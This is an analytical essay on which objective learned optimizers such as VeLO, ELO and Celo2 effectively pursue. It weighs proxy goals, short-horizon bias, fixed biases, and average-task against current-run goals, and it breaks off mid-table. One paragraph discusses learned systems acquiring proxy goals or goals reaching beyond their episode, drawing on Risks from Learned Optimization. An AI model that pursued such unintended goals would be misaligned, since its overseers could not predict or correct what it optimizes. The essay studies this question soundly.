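Even with an unbiased estimate, meta-training may not train the optimizer enough on late steps. Huang and colleagues argue this to motivate ELO ("efficient long-horizon learning"), their July 2026 meta-training method. Most methods start every inner run from random weights, so every run contains early steps but only the longer ones contain late steps. Late steps also give noisier meta-gradients, because the optimizer's errors have had time to build up and the run may be diverging. The optimizer therefore learns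 to handle the early part of a run first, and meta-training keeps using compute on that part afterward.

ELO saves the state of each run at its lowest loss, after which the run had stalled or diverged. The next run resumes from that state with a set probability, 0.8 in the final version. Each run lasts only 100 to 2,000 steps, but it can continue from where an earlier one was saved. The furthest step meta-training reached rose from 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 to 91,221 with a probability of 0.9.

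Frequent resuming made meta-training unstable, so Huang and colleagues added a teacher, a hand-designed optimizer (Adam or Muon). At first, the teacher updates the model, and the meta-loss measures only how closely the learned optimizer's proposed updates match the teacher's in direction and size. The weight on imitation then falls steadily, and by the end the meta-loss is the inner task loss alone.

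With a simple learned optimizer that processes each weight separately, ELO raised the accuracy of a vision transformer trained for 50,000 steps on the ImageNet photo collection from 32.1% to 75.2%. With Celo2, which was much stronger to begin with, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.4%. Longer runs do not explain all of these gains, because imitation without resuming already produced a substantial improvement. Resuming added a further gain, which grew in the later part of training.

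The best resume probability varied with the length of the training run. The lowest setting, 0.1, worked best on a 10,000-step image task, while higher settings worked better on a language model trained for about 19,000 steps. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not be the whole explanation, but the result fits the pattern that Wu and colleagues found.

ELO estimates its meta-gradients with PES, so it mainly changes what gets scored. Late steps enter the total more often than before, which moves the target towards long runs. But the total is still a sum of the losses at each step, not the loss at the end of the run. For much of meta-training, it also includes how closely the learned optimizer resembles Adam or Muon, which is not a loss of the trained model.

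### A proxy goal, or the score itself?

A rule selected on short runs behaves as if its target were to reduce the loss quickly. One could call this a proxy goal, since the real aim was low loss at the end of a long run, or simply the short-horizon objective on which meta-training scored the rule.

When training runs are scored after only a few steps, a learned optimizer is better described as pursuing the score itself than as pursuing a proxy for training progress. Such a proxy is by definition not scored, and here the early loss was the score. The experiment's designers used a proxy when they let the loss at step 100 stand in for the loss at step 20,000. The rule did well by the measure they chose. In the MNIST experiment, schedules tuned for short horizons generally had lower early losses than those tuned for long horizons, and fell behind only later.

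The two descriptions also make different predictions within the horizon. A rule with a general goal of quick reduction should cut the loss as fast as it can whatever its horizon was, while a rule that pursues its score should accept a high loss early in the run whenever that lowers the loss at the scored step. Wu and colleagues' schedule for step 250 behaved in the second way. It barely reduced the loss in the steep directions at first, and it kept its learning rate high for about 50 steps before starting to lower it. Selection for the final loss produced this behavior even though 250 steps is a very short run by the standards of deep learning. The steady change in the best decay exponent from 100 to 20,000 steps is also consistent with a rule that pursues its score.

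Wu and colleagues also noticed in early trials that weak tuning sometimes left the settings stuck at values that happened to work well over long runs. They warned against relying on this, since a better tuning method would then give worse results. This is what one would expect if the problem is the score itself, and optimizing it more exactly makes long runs worse.

However, "quick loss reduction" does not describe every rule well throughout a long run. The MNIST schedule was scored at step 100, and that score provides no target for step 5,000. The schedule still follows its formula at step 5,000, but it would be a stretch to say that it is still pursuing the earlier score. The description does fit the rules that Wu and colleagues adjusted during training at every step, because their five-step horizon moved forward with the run.

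Biased segment estimates are harder to classify. In the Adam experiment, the official score was the average loss over all 10,000 steps, and the learning rate moved in a direction that made this score worse, so it was plainly not serving that score. It may not have served the sum of the segment losses either, because truncated gradients need not be the gradient of any function, as Metz and colleagues note in their 2019 paper. "Proxy" is a more natural word here, because a quick fall within each segment replaced the measure the designers had specified. Attempts to correct for short horizons can also make the target harder to classify. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) calls the problem "myopia" and has the meta-learner generate its own target, which contains information about later learning. A rule selected this way would be serving a forecast of long-run progress, although its scored horizon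 is still short.

Learned optimizers can also fail on long runs for reasons other than a short meta-training horizon. Thérien and colleagues ran theirs for 25,000 steps, 25 times longer than in meta-training. The standard versions stalled, became unstable or diverged. Versions that rescaled the model's starting weights, outputs and updates according to its width kept improving, even though they were meta-trained with the same average-loss score and the same 1,000-step horizon. The team suspects that the rescaling keeps signals inside the model stable. Short-horizon bias usually makes steps too small, so a run that diverges after 8,000 steps is weak evidence that the optimizer is pursuing quick loss reduction.

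VeLO's practice runs went to their assigned end, and only the loss at that point counted, so none of this is a reason to attribute such a target to VeLO. On runs within the range of lengths it was selected on, the end-of-run loss is a better candidate for its target than the loss after the next step.

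## Optimizers selected on one loss and run on another

VeLO's scores and gradients both came from training losses, which makes its possible targets hard to tell apart. Other learned optimizers avoid this problem, because designers can score a practice run on anything they can measure. Rezk and colleagues mention scores based on validation loss, resource use and speed. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes scoring an optimizer by how close it gets to a known solution. Before VeLO, several of its designers built optimizers whose scores and gradients came from different sources. These systems cast doubt on the simplest account of a learned optimizer's target, which is that it pursues the loss whose gradient it receives.

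| Learned optimizer | Main inputs during an inner run | Score in meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | Training gradients, training loss, progress through the run | Training loss at the last step |
| Validation-scored (2019) | Training gradients | Average validation loss |
| RNN MLP (2020) | Training gradients, training loss, a validation loss | Average loss on separate validation data |
| Robustness-scored (2019) | Gradients from clean images | Validation loss on corrupted images |
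| Unsupervised (2018) | Neuron activity on unlabelled data | Classification from the model's features |

### Training gradients and a validation score

A model can lower its training loss by memorizing its examples, which often raises its loss on held-out data. So an optimizer selected on one of these losses may do badly on the other.

In a 2019 paper on problems in meta-training, Metz and colleagues meta-trained two versions of a small learned optimizer, one scored on average training loss over a training run and the other on average validation loss. The optimizer was a network of about 1,000 weights that ran once for each weight of the model being trained. Both versions received the gradient of the training loss, running averages of that gradient, the weight's current value and the step number. In each run, the optimizer trained a small convolutional network to sort images into ten classes.

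On classes not used in meta-training, the training-scored version lowered the training loss faster than hand-designed optimizers but did poorly on test data. The validation-scored version reached a lower test loss than Adam, even though the team had tuned eight of Adam's settings for held-out performance, trying more than 2,000 combinations. It also generalized better than the training-scored version on a deeper network and a different dataset.

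If each version pursued the loss whose gradient it received, the two would have the same target, so this simplest answer needs some addition to explain the difference between them. It does not seem to be enough to add that the validation-scored version is slower, which gives the model less opportunity to memorize. The tuned Adam could slow down too, since its settings included learning-rate decay and two penalties on large weights, and it still ended with a higher test loss.

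This comparison is informative because the two versions differ only in their score. Results for a single optimizer are much harder to interpret. When Rezk and colleagues used VeLO to train an image classifier on ImageNet, its final training loss was 0.105, more than twice Adam's 0.047, but its validation loss was the lowest of the six optimizers they tested. From that task alone, one might guess that VeLO's designers had selected it on validation loss.

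In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) gave VeLO's predecessor, the RNN MLP, both the training loss and, every ten steps, a validation loss. They divided each dataset into four parts: one for gradients, one for the validation loss given to the optimizer, one for the score and one for final tests. The RNN MLP could therefore respond to overfitting as it happened, although it never received the gradient of a validation loss. On a small residual network, it performed about as well as two hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates, and the network did not overfit later in the run. "It pursues validation loss" describes the RNN MLP more naturally than the 2019 optimizer, because the RNN MLP receives an estimate of that loss.

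Designers still use held-out scores. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) reports that optimizers selected on validation loss took about 200 iterations to reach a test loss that tuned baselines reached only after 600. Choi and colleagues scored their 2026 optimizer on held-out loss after every update, but built the updates from past training gradients. On a vision transformer, its test accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25.4% for Adam at default settings. VeLO, which was selected on training loss, reached 35.2% on the same task. The two learned optimizers differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of their scores, but VeLO's result shows that an optimizer can perform well on held-out data without being selected on a held-out score.

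### Clean gradients and a robustness score

In *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) scored their optimizer on a loss that differed more from the one supplying its gradients. In each inner run, the optimizer trained a four-layer image classifier on clean photographs, and its score was the classifier's validation loss on corrupted ones. During meta-training, the optimizer never received a gradient from a corrupted image.

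One experiment corrupted images with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Classifiers that the learned optimizer had trained on clean images handled this noise better than Adam's did, even when Adam had trained on noisy images. Above a standard deviation of 0.08, Adam did better with the classifiers it had trained on noisy images. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score, because Adam had no learning-rate decay or regularization and the learned optimizer could produce both.

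The other experiment had a better control, a second learned optimizer scored on clean validation images. The robustness score covered seven kinds of corruption, and the team kept two more for testing. They tracked four of the nine. The robustness-scored optimizer beat the clean-scored one on shot noise, which was part of its score, and on frosted-glass blur, which was held out. The clean-scored optimizer did better on fog and on changes in brightness. (One passage of the paper lists brightness as the only exception, but the abstract and another passage also list fog.) Brightness was one of the seven corruptions in the score, so selecting for average robustness did not improve robustness to every corruption in the score.

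Both learned optimizers received gradients of the same clean loss, so that loss cannot explain why one produced classifiers more robust to blur. Describing the robustness-scored optimizer as pursuing low loss on corrupted images is also strange, because its inputs contain no information about corruption and it would produce the same updates if the user planned to test the classifier only on clean images. Whatever in the optimizer makes its classifiers more robust must already be in its weights when the run begins.

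### An update rule with no loss to follow

In unsupervised learning, a model trains on unlabelled data, and its designers hope it will develop features useful for later tasks. The usual methods minimize a substitute loss, such as the error in reconstructing the input. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) showed that the loss of a variational autoencoder, a standard model of this type, kept improving throughout training, even though its features became much less useful for classification after a certain point.

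The team therefore meta-trained an update rule that has no inner task loss. A small network at each neuron receives the neuron's activity and a signal from the layer above, and its outputs determine how the weights change. The small networks also generate these signals, which travel backwards through the model as gradients do but don't measure any error. To score the update rule, which never received labels, the outer loop fitted a linear classifier to the model's features using a few labelled examples, then tested it on others.

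With ten labelled examples per class, the resulting features gave better accuracy on two unfamiliar image datasets than either the autoencoder's features or ordinary supervised training on the same examples. The rule also worked on models built from step functions, which provide no useful gradient, and reached twice the accuracy of an untrained network.

The optimizer here isn't given the gradient of any loss, so it can't be said to pursue the loss whose gradient it is given. One could search for an implicit loss that its updates descend, but there may be none, as with VeLO's normalized meta-gradients.

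One result counts against the other obvious candidate, later classification accuracy. After 30 hours of meta-training on images, the rule could also train a model on film reviews, improving on an untrained network by almost 10%. After 200 hours, it did poorly on the reviews, although its score on the image tasks was still improving. Further selection for useful features had made the rule worse at producing them from text, which looks more like specialization to images than a general aim of making features useful.

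*Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) meta-trains rules that change a transformer's connections using only the network's activity or a target that the network generates for itself. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) writes the inner loss as readable formulas. Each layer follows the gradient of its own short formula, built from quantities in that layer and nearby ones. Meta-training adjusts the coefficients in these formulas so that the whole network ends with a low global loss.

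In one test, the network classified handwritten digits from a single row of pixels, and the global loss measured its classification errors. The first layer's formula could not include the labels or the network's final output. Its largest terms reward strong outputs, restrain the weights and depend on activity in the second layer. On digits not used in meta-training, the network reached 67% accuracy, compared with 63% when the first layer kept its random starting weights and 71% with ordinary gradient training.

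The simplest answer is true of this first layer, which descends the loss whose gradient it receives. But that loss is a proxy for the classification loss, which the designers scored. Here the formula shows the proxy directly, whereas in VeLO any proxy would be hidden among the weights of an LSTM.

### A target or a fixed bias

A less ambitious explanation is that the validation-scored and robustness-scored optimizers might each follow the training loss with a fixed bias towards certain kinds of solution, which meta-training might have selected because it improved the score. Such a rule wouldn't need validation loss or robustness as a target.

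Ordinary optimizers already have biases like this. *Towards Practical Second-Order Optimizers in Deep Learning* (2025) defines implicit regularization as a training algorithm's tendency to favour solutions that generalize well, without any explicit penalty in the loss. The best-known example is that SGD tends to settle in flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. *Improving Generalization and Convergence by Enhancing Implicit Regularization* (2024) calls this the most popular explanation of implicit regularization. SGD doesn't measure flatness, and nobody would infer from this tendency that flatness is its goal.

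The team behind the RNN MLP looked for a similar bias with a loss that has many equally good solutions:

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2$$

Every point with $x=y$ has a loss of zero. The two components of the gradient, $(x-y,\; y-x)$, are equal and opposite, so SGD leaves $x+y$ unchanged. Starting from (3, 1), it moves straight to (2, 2), the nearest solution, and stops. Adam also went to the nearest solution in the team's test. The RNN MLP moved towards the line of solutions but also drifted towards (0, 0), as if the loss included a penalty on large weights.

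This drift most likely comes from a tendency to shrink weights, which helped models generalize in meta-training and persists where it has no benefit. The inner task loss can't explain the drift, because the loss at (0, 0) is no lower than at (2, 2), and neither can validation loss, because this problem has no data to hold out. The drift is good evidence for a fixed bias, but only on one very simple problem.

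For the robustness-scored optimizer, a bias could do the same work as a target. Take a linear model that predicts $y$ from inputs $x$ using weights $w$, and add independent noise $n$ with variance $s^2$ to each input. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[(w \cdot (x+n) - y)^2\right] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + s^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The gradient of this noisy loss is the clean gradient plus $2s^2 w$. A rule that receives only clean gradients can therefore perform exact gradient descent on the noisy loss by also shrinking each weight by a fixed proportion at every step. The descriptions "it pursues low loss under noise" and "it follows the clean loss with a bias towards small weights" would both fit these updates.

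The real classifier was not linear, so the match would be approximate at best. But Metz and colleagues point out that their optimizer receives each weight's value and could therefore shrink the weights in this way. If it did, its mixed results would be less surprising, because a change in brightness shifts all the pixels together. The resulting error in the linear model therefore depends on the sum of the weights, not on their individual sizes.

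The two descriptions imply different behavior when conditions change. If the noise in the linear example doubled, the right penalty would be four times as large. A system that pursued low loss under noise would adjust its penalty if it had information about the change, while a fixed bias would stay the same. The robustness-scored optimizer has no input that carries information about the noise, so calling robustness its target doesn't help predict what it will do in a run.

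The RNN MLP is a harder case because it receives a validation loss and could regularize more strongly when that loss rises. The model it trains does not overfit, but this could result from either such an adjustment or constant shrinkage. Changing only the validation loss it receives would help distinguish the two.

Not all validation-scored optimizers share this bias, so different update rules can apparently do well on the same kind of score in different ways. Each update in Choi and colleagues' system is a weighted sum of past gradients, with one set of coefficients for each group of weights. If $x$ and $y$ were in the same group, every update would leave $x+y$ unchanged, so the drift towards (0, 0) could not occur.

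### An attempt at a selectable target

Metz and colleagues wanted an optimizer that let users configure more than the number of steps, for example to target validation loss or to run without a planned length. They "had trouble meta-training such models" and left the problem open.

This failure is weak evidence about VeLO's own target, because a single set of weights would have had to learn several ways of training a model, and meta-training was already difficult with one. Success would have been more informative, because researchers could then have changed the requested target while keeping the optimizer's weights, the model and the data the same, and compared the updates. A single fixed bias could not explain a difference between the settings.

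Even so, a working switch might only turn weight shrinkage on and off. It would support the idea of a target only if the validation setting produced strong shrinkage on tasks where large weights led to overfitting, and little or none on tasks where they didn't.

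## The average over tasks and the loss of the current run

The meta-objective scores a setting of $\theta$ over many inner runs, but a deployed optimizer acts in only one run at a time. Write $\tau$ for a task from the meta-training mix and $\ell_N^\tau(\theta)$ for the end-of-run loss when an optimizer with weights $\theta$ trains a model on that task. Setting aside VeLO's normalized meta-gradients, which left it without an exact function of this kind, the meta-objective is

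$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\ell_N^\tau(\theta)\right]$$

Changing $\theta$ can change the loss in every run, but $\theta$ is frozen. The optimizer's memory also resets between runs, and nothing passes from one user's model to another's, so an update to a user's model can change the loss only in the current run. Even if the optimizer pursued the average loss over tasks, it could lower that average while training a click-prediction model only by lowering that model's loss.

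The two targets are therefore closer than the terms "meta-objective" and "inner task loss" suggest. Whether they are the same depends on what the goal refers to.

### What "lower the loss" could refer to

A learned optimizer's goal could have at least three contents:

- lower the average loss over the meta-training tasks (the average goal)
- lower one particular loss function, such as the error of a certain model on a certain set of clicks (the fixed-loss goal)
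- lower whatever loss this run has, by its last step (the current-run goal)

A taxi driver could have similar goals. She might want the city's passengers to arrive on time on average, to reach 14 Elm Street, or to take whoever is in the cab wherever they are going. With the last goal, she can drive to Elm Street at noon and to the airport at one without her goal changing. "Whoever is in the cab" refers to different people on different trips, just as "this run" refers to different runs.

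The fixed-loss goal fits deployment poorly. VeLO's weights are the same for every user, and most users' loss functions played no part in meta-training, so VeLO would have to acquire a new fixed-loss goal at the start of each run and lose it at the end. That description is possible, but the current-run goal explains why VeLO would acquire that particular goal in that run.

Philosophers of biology describe the same pattern in animals. Selection favoured the chameleon's colour-changing mechanism because it matched the animal's skin to its surroundings, whatever their colour. On a branch of an unusual brown, the mechanism's function is to produce that brown, even if no ancestor ever sat on such a branch. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls the general function "relational" and the specific one, producing this brown, "adapted". Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived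 Proper Functions* argues that every theory that bases functions on past selection needs these notions. In these terms, lowering whatever loss the run has would be a relational function of VeLO, and lowering the click-prediction loss would be an adapted one.

Taken literally, the average goal doesn't explain why learned optimizers often lower the loss on tasks outside the meta-training mix, since those losses aren't part of the average. Choi and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on classification tasks of 160 steps, and it then trained small language models without retraining. After 250,000 updates, it was still ahead of Adam on one of them and about level on another. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 only on small image tasks, but it matched a well-tuned version of Adam on reinforcement learning tasks, where VeLO stalled at a much lower return.

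These results favour the current-run goal over the average goal, but they don't show that either optimizer has a goal. SGD also lowers losses that nobody had thought of when it was invented, because following the gradient works for a wide range of functions.

A goal of lowering only the current run's loss is also consistent with how VeLO was selected. Each score in its meta-training was the final loss of the run that had just finished, and an optimizer that lowers the final loss in each run will have a low average. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses "purpose" for what training selected a system to do, and "goal" for the objective the system itself pursues, if any. In these terms, VeLO's purpose could be a low average loss over tasks while its goal, if it has one, concerns only the current run.

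Training could in principle produce goals about the wider world instead. In a forum comment about AI systems that seek reward, Meinke points out that pretraining might favour goals that refer to something in the real world over similar goals limited to the current episode. This is a reasonable concern for language models, which learn about the world from text during pretraining. VeLO had no such pretraining, and none of its inputs carry information about other runs, so it would have nothing to act on if it had a goal about them.

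The current-run goal may still be too broad. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the question of how to tell a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. VeLO does worse on very large models, so "lower whatever loss this run has, if the model is fairly small" would fit its record better. The worse results on large models could reflect VeLO's goal or a limit on its ability. The second reading seems more natural, since nothing in meta-training rewarded poor results on large models.

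### How selection on an average produces adaptation

It may seem that selection for a good average would produce an optimizer that treats every task as an average one. This is true only if the optimizer can't respond to differences between tasks. Let $c$ stand for everything it has received so far in a run, and $u(c)$ for the update it produces in response. For a single decision, the average loss is

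$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\ell(u(c), \tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\ell(u(c), \tau) \mid c\right]\Big]$$

If the optimizer can respond to each input $c$ separately, it achieves the lowest average loss across tasks by choosing the best update for each $c$. That update minimizes the average loss over the tasks that could have produced $c$, weighted by their probabilities given $c$. As the inputs narrow down the possible tasks, this average gets closer to the loss on the current task.

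*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for systems that predict sequences. Two biased coins illustrate the argument. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. In each run, someone picks a coin at random and flips it repeatedly, and the system predicts each flip. Its score is the average log loss, which penalizes giving a low probability to the actual outcome.

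The best constant prediction is a 50% chance of heads, which is wrong for both coins. The best strategy also starts at 50%, but it moves to 82% after one head and 89% after two. Over a sequence of any length, its total log loss is at most one bit higher than that of a predictor given the coin's bias from the start. Selecting for low average loss across coins therefore favours a strategy that adapts to the coin in use.

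Trained networks can come close to this ideal. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared meta-trained networks with the best possible strategies on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, which involve choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The networks behaved like the best possible strategies and had a similar computational structure, in that each could approximately simulate the other.

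*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that a frozen network adapts optimally in this way, using only its changing activations, when it is flexible enough to represent the best strategy and meta-training has fully converged. VeLO probably meets neither condition. Its lower network is tiny, and its designers ended meta-training without any sign that it had reached an optimum. Training a neural network is also far more complicated than predicting coin flips. The theory describes the behaviour that selection for average performance across tasks favours, and VeLO may have developed that behaviour only partially.

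### One step size for two losses

The average and the current loss do separate when an optimizer cannot adapt. Take a shallow loss $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ and a steep loss $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 4x^2$, both starting at $x=1$. The optimizer takes one step of gradient descent and has to use the same step size $\alpha$ for both. The gradients at the start are 1 and 4, so the step moves $x$ to $1-\alpha$ on the shallow loss and to $1-4\alpha$ on the steep one. The average loss after the step is

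$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2 + 2(1-4\alpha)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-\alpha) + 16(1-4\alpha) = 0$, so the best step size is $\alpha = 17/65$, or about 0.26.

| Step size | Shallow loss | Steep loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 2.000 | 1.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.281 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 17/65 | 0.273 | 0.004 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

A step size of 1 would bring the shallow loss to zero, but the optimizer selected for the best average leaves it at 0.27. A user who has only the shallow loss gets a worse result because the average also includes a steep loss that other users might have.

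The gap disappears if the optimizer can respond to its first gradient. It could then use a step size of 1 when the gradient is 1, and 1/4 when the gradient is 4. Both losses would go to zero, and the best optimizer for the average would also be the best one for each run.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes a broad class of methods with this structure. A single model learns to solve many related problems, and training minimizes its expected loss over all of them:

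$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(\hat{y}_\theta(x);\, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ describes a problem, $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ is the model's solution, and $f$ measures how bad the solution is. An ideal model would give the best solution to every problem. A real one usually falls somewhat short on each, and researchers call the shortfall the amortization gap. The shared step size is an extreme case in which the model must give the same answer to every problem.

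### Who made the trade?

When the optimizer applies a step size of 17/65 to the shallow loss, it seems to be pursuing the average, since 17/65 is the best step size for the average and not for either loss alone.

But an optimizer that aims to lower the loss of the current run can choose the same step size. Suppose it cannot tell which of the two losses it has and treats them as equally likely. It would then minimize the expected loss of its run by choosing 17/65, because the arithmetic is identical. It would take the steep loss into account because the current run might have it, not because another run might. We therefore can't tell from the step size alone which of the two goals the optimizer has.

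It is simpler to attribute neither goal to this rule. Meta-training produced the step size of 17/65 as a compromise between the two losses, and the rule only applies it. Suppose that after meta-training, 99% of users have the shallow loss. The best step size for the average would then be about 0.71. Repeating meta-training on the new mix would find it, but the existing rule would still multiply gradients by 17/65. The rule cannot respond to the change, whether we describe it as a different average or as different odds for the current run.

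The compromise also depends on how the designers scored the runs. If they had divided the steep loss by four when computing the score, the best step size would have been 5/17, or about 0.29. If they had normalized each loss's meta-gradient, the two would have cancelled out at any step size between 1/4 and 1. These choices change only the number by which the rule multiplies its inputs.

People make the same kind of trade when they tune hand-designed optimizers. Metz and colleagues got baselines for the RNN MLP, VeLO's predecessor, by trying 1,000 random settings across all their tasks and keeping the one that did best on average. They also tuned settings for each task separately. Adam with the best average settings has been through a selection process much like the one in the example, but few people would conclude that it pursues average performance over those tasks.

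VeLO is a harder case because it can adapt to differences between tasks, for example by using a large step size in some runs and a small one in others. This adaptation reduces the compromise between tasks, but VeLO's weights still carry a compromise like the shared step size wherever the inputs are ambiguous or the network is too small to use them.

### What VeLO gives up on a single task

To measure how much better VeLO could be on one task, Metz and colleagues continued its meta-training on that task alone, which was to train a small language model for 2,000 steps. VeLO initially reached a given loss 3.2 times as fast as Adam. After about five days of further meta-training on 16 accelerator chips, it was 4.2 times as fast.

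VeLO's general-purpose weights were thus not the best for this task. But the gain may not have come from undoing a compromise, because meta-training was unfinished and more of it might have helped even without one. The specialized version was also generally about 10% better on a model four times as wide, so some of the improvement was not specific to the original model. If specializing had made VeLO worse at unrelated tasks, that would be better evidence of a compromise, but the team's transfer tests used the same type of model in different sizes.

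Comparing many learned optimizers gives similar evidence. On an extended benchmark of 109 tasks, VeLO was on average more than seven times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. When the team took the best result on each task from 76 learned optimizers, including other designs and earlier versions of VeLO, the average rose to more than eleven times. Some of this increase is luck, since the best of 76 noisy results tends to look better than it really is. But the team's interpretation, that different learned optimizers suit different tasks, is plausible.

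These results show that VeLO's weights can perform well on average across tasks without being the best weights for a single task. They don't show that VeLO gives up performance in one run for the sake of others, because an optimizer that pursued the current run's loss with limited skill would leave the same room for improvement.

### When the inner task loss is a meta-loss

A learned optimizer such as VeLO can train another learned optimizer, the student, whose weights are $\psi$. The student trains small models, and its meta-loss measures how well they turn out. VeLO receives the gradient of this meta-loss with respect to $\psi$ and updates $\psi$ as it would update the weights of an image classifier, so the student's meta-loss is VeLO's inner task loss.

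VeLO's meta-training mix had already included small tasks of this type, in which the students trained simple image classifiers for at most 100 steps. Some students were small networks, and others consisted only of adjustable settings for SGD or Adam. The designers added these tasks hoping that VeLO could later train learned optimizers like itself.

VeLO's results as a teacher were mixed:

| Student and its tasks | Result with VeLO as the teacher |
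|---|---|
| Small networks, one task each, gradients from evolution strategies | Matched or beat tuned Adam in two of three set-ups, diverged in the other |
| Small networks, one task each, gradients from backpropagation | Matched or beat tuned Adam in all five set-ups, but with unstable training |
| Small network, mixture of four image datasets | Matched tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own architecture, same mixture | Diverged with small batches; more stable with larger ones, but behind tuned Adam |
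| VeLO's own architecture, full-scale meta-training | Improved at first, then diverged after about 500 steps |
| RNN MLP architecture, full-scale meta-training | Improved steadily |

The full-scale tests used about 4,000 machines. The RNN MLP student eventually matched tuned Adam on more than half of the evaluation tasks, but did no better than that. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were not achievable at the time.

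The failures are weak evidence about VeLO's target. Training VeLO's own architecture became much more stable when the team made the batches four times as large, which reduces the noise in the gradients. The steady progress with the RNN MLP suggests that the architecture's unusual structure was also part of the problem. Noisy gradients and an unusual architecture can both make the task harder for an optimizer, whatever it is pursuing.

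If VeLO had succeeded in training a copy of its own architecture, it would still not have been pursuing its own meta-objective, even though the student's meta-loss came from nearly the same set-up as VeLO's. VeLO's meta-objective scores VeLO's own weights, $\theta$, while the student's meta-loss is roughly the same function, $L$, evaluated at the student's weights, $\psi$. VeLO can change $\psi$ during the run, but $\theta$ is frozen, so $L(\theta)$ stays the same however good the student becomes.

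Success would be what we would expect if VeLO's goal were to lower the loss of the current run, which here is a meta-loss. Metz and colleagues compare the idea to "self-hosting" compilers, which can compile their own source code. A compiler processes its own source code by the same rules as any other program, so we can explain the result without supposing that the compiler aims to reproduce itself.

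One could broaden the average goal to cover low losses achieved by any optimizer. Training a good student would serve this goal and the current-run goal equally well. The two would conflict only if the student's meta-loss rewarded something else, such as leaving its own models with high losses. An optimizer with the current-run goal would then train the student to meet that objective, while one with the broad average goal would not. VeLO would have little basis for treating such a student differently, because it would receive the same kind of inputs as in any other run.

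In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), a run could affect later runs. The team started with ten randomly initialized learned optimizers and had them train one another, without any hand-designed optimizer. About every three hours, the team compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. Progress was slow at first, then sped up as the optimizers got better at training each other. After ten days, the optimizers outperformed Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

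A good update in this system could improve an optimizer that later trained many others, so a run could have effects after it ended. But the optimizer producing the update would still cause those later improvements by lowering its student's meta-loss, which was the loss of its current run.

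## What an optimizer's behaviour shows about its objective

The candidate objectives imply different behaviour during a training run. An optimizer trying to minimize the loss after the next step should lower the loss as fast as it can throughout the run, regardless of the run's length. One trying to minimize the loss at the end of the run should accept a higher loss for much of the run if this leads to a lower final loss, so its updates should depend on how many steps remain. The behaviour of an optimizer pursuing a proxy depends on the proxy. For example, one that keeps its step sizes on a fixed curve should follow that curve even on tasks where another curve would work better. The meta-objective implies no distinct behaviour, because within a single run it coincides with the current loss.

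VeLO's behaviour is strong evidence that it isn't trying to minimize the next-step loss. It is much weaker evidence that VeLO is trying to minimize the end-of-run loss, because a learned habit of shrinking updates in response to a cue would produce very similar behaviour.

### The late drop

Metz and colleagues warn that with VeLO the loss can level off and, in extreme cases, rise for part of the run. This alone shows little about VeLO's objective, since a poor optimizer can also stall or raise the loss.

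Their test of different run lengths is more informative. They used VeLO to train a fully connected network and a convolutional network for between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, stating the length in advance each time. On both tasks, the loss fell sharply just before the stated end. So at step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run, the loss had not yet fallen sharply, although the 1,000-step run shows that VeLO could have made it do so by then. The two runs used the same task and the same VeLO weights, and differed only in their stated length. An optimizer aimed at the next-step loss would have no reason to delay the fall in the longer run.

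The team also recorded the size of VeLO's updates for each tensor while it trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. Step sizes grew quickly at the start and then shrank gradually, although nobody had programmed this warm-up and decay into VeLO. Step sizes also differed by as much as six orders of magnitude between tensors, even within one model, a spread that none of the hand-designed optimizers in the comparison produced.

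### An aim, or a schedule with a clock

The loss may drop late in a VeLO run because the optimizer aims for a low final loss, even if progress is slow until then. VeLO may instead follow a schedule based on the nine inputs that encode the fraction of training completed. Smaller steps late in a noisy run let the loss fall, so a rule that shrinks updates as training nears its end would produce the late drop without comparing any outcomes.

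People choose hand-written learning-rate schedules because they improve the final loss, but few would say that a schedule itself has a target. For example, in their tests on larger models, Metz and colleagues gave Adam a learning rate that rose over the first 5% of steps and then fell along a cosine curve.

VeLO's schedule is more flexible than a cosine curve because the scale of its updates varies with the task and the tensor, so VeLO must be responding to something besides elapsed training time. But the schedule had the same general shape in different kinds of models, as one would expect if elapsed time controlled the shape and the other inputs controlled the scale.

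### Training past the stated end

People often want to train a model for longer than they first planned. Metz and colleagues tested ways of doing this with VeLO on 620 tasks. They split each task's 20,000 steps between two VeLO runs at a random point, on average halfway. They compared four ways of starting the second run, and also trained each model in a single 20,000-step run.

| Method | What changes at the join | Result |
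|---|---|---|
| Naïve continue | Nothing; the step count runs past the stated length | Worst in 52% of experiments |
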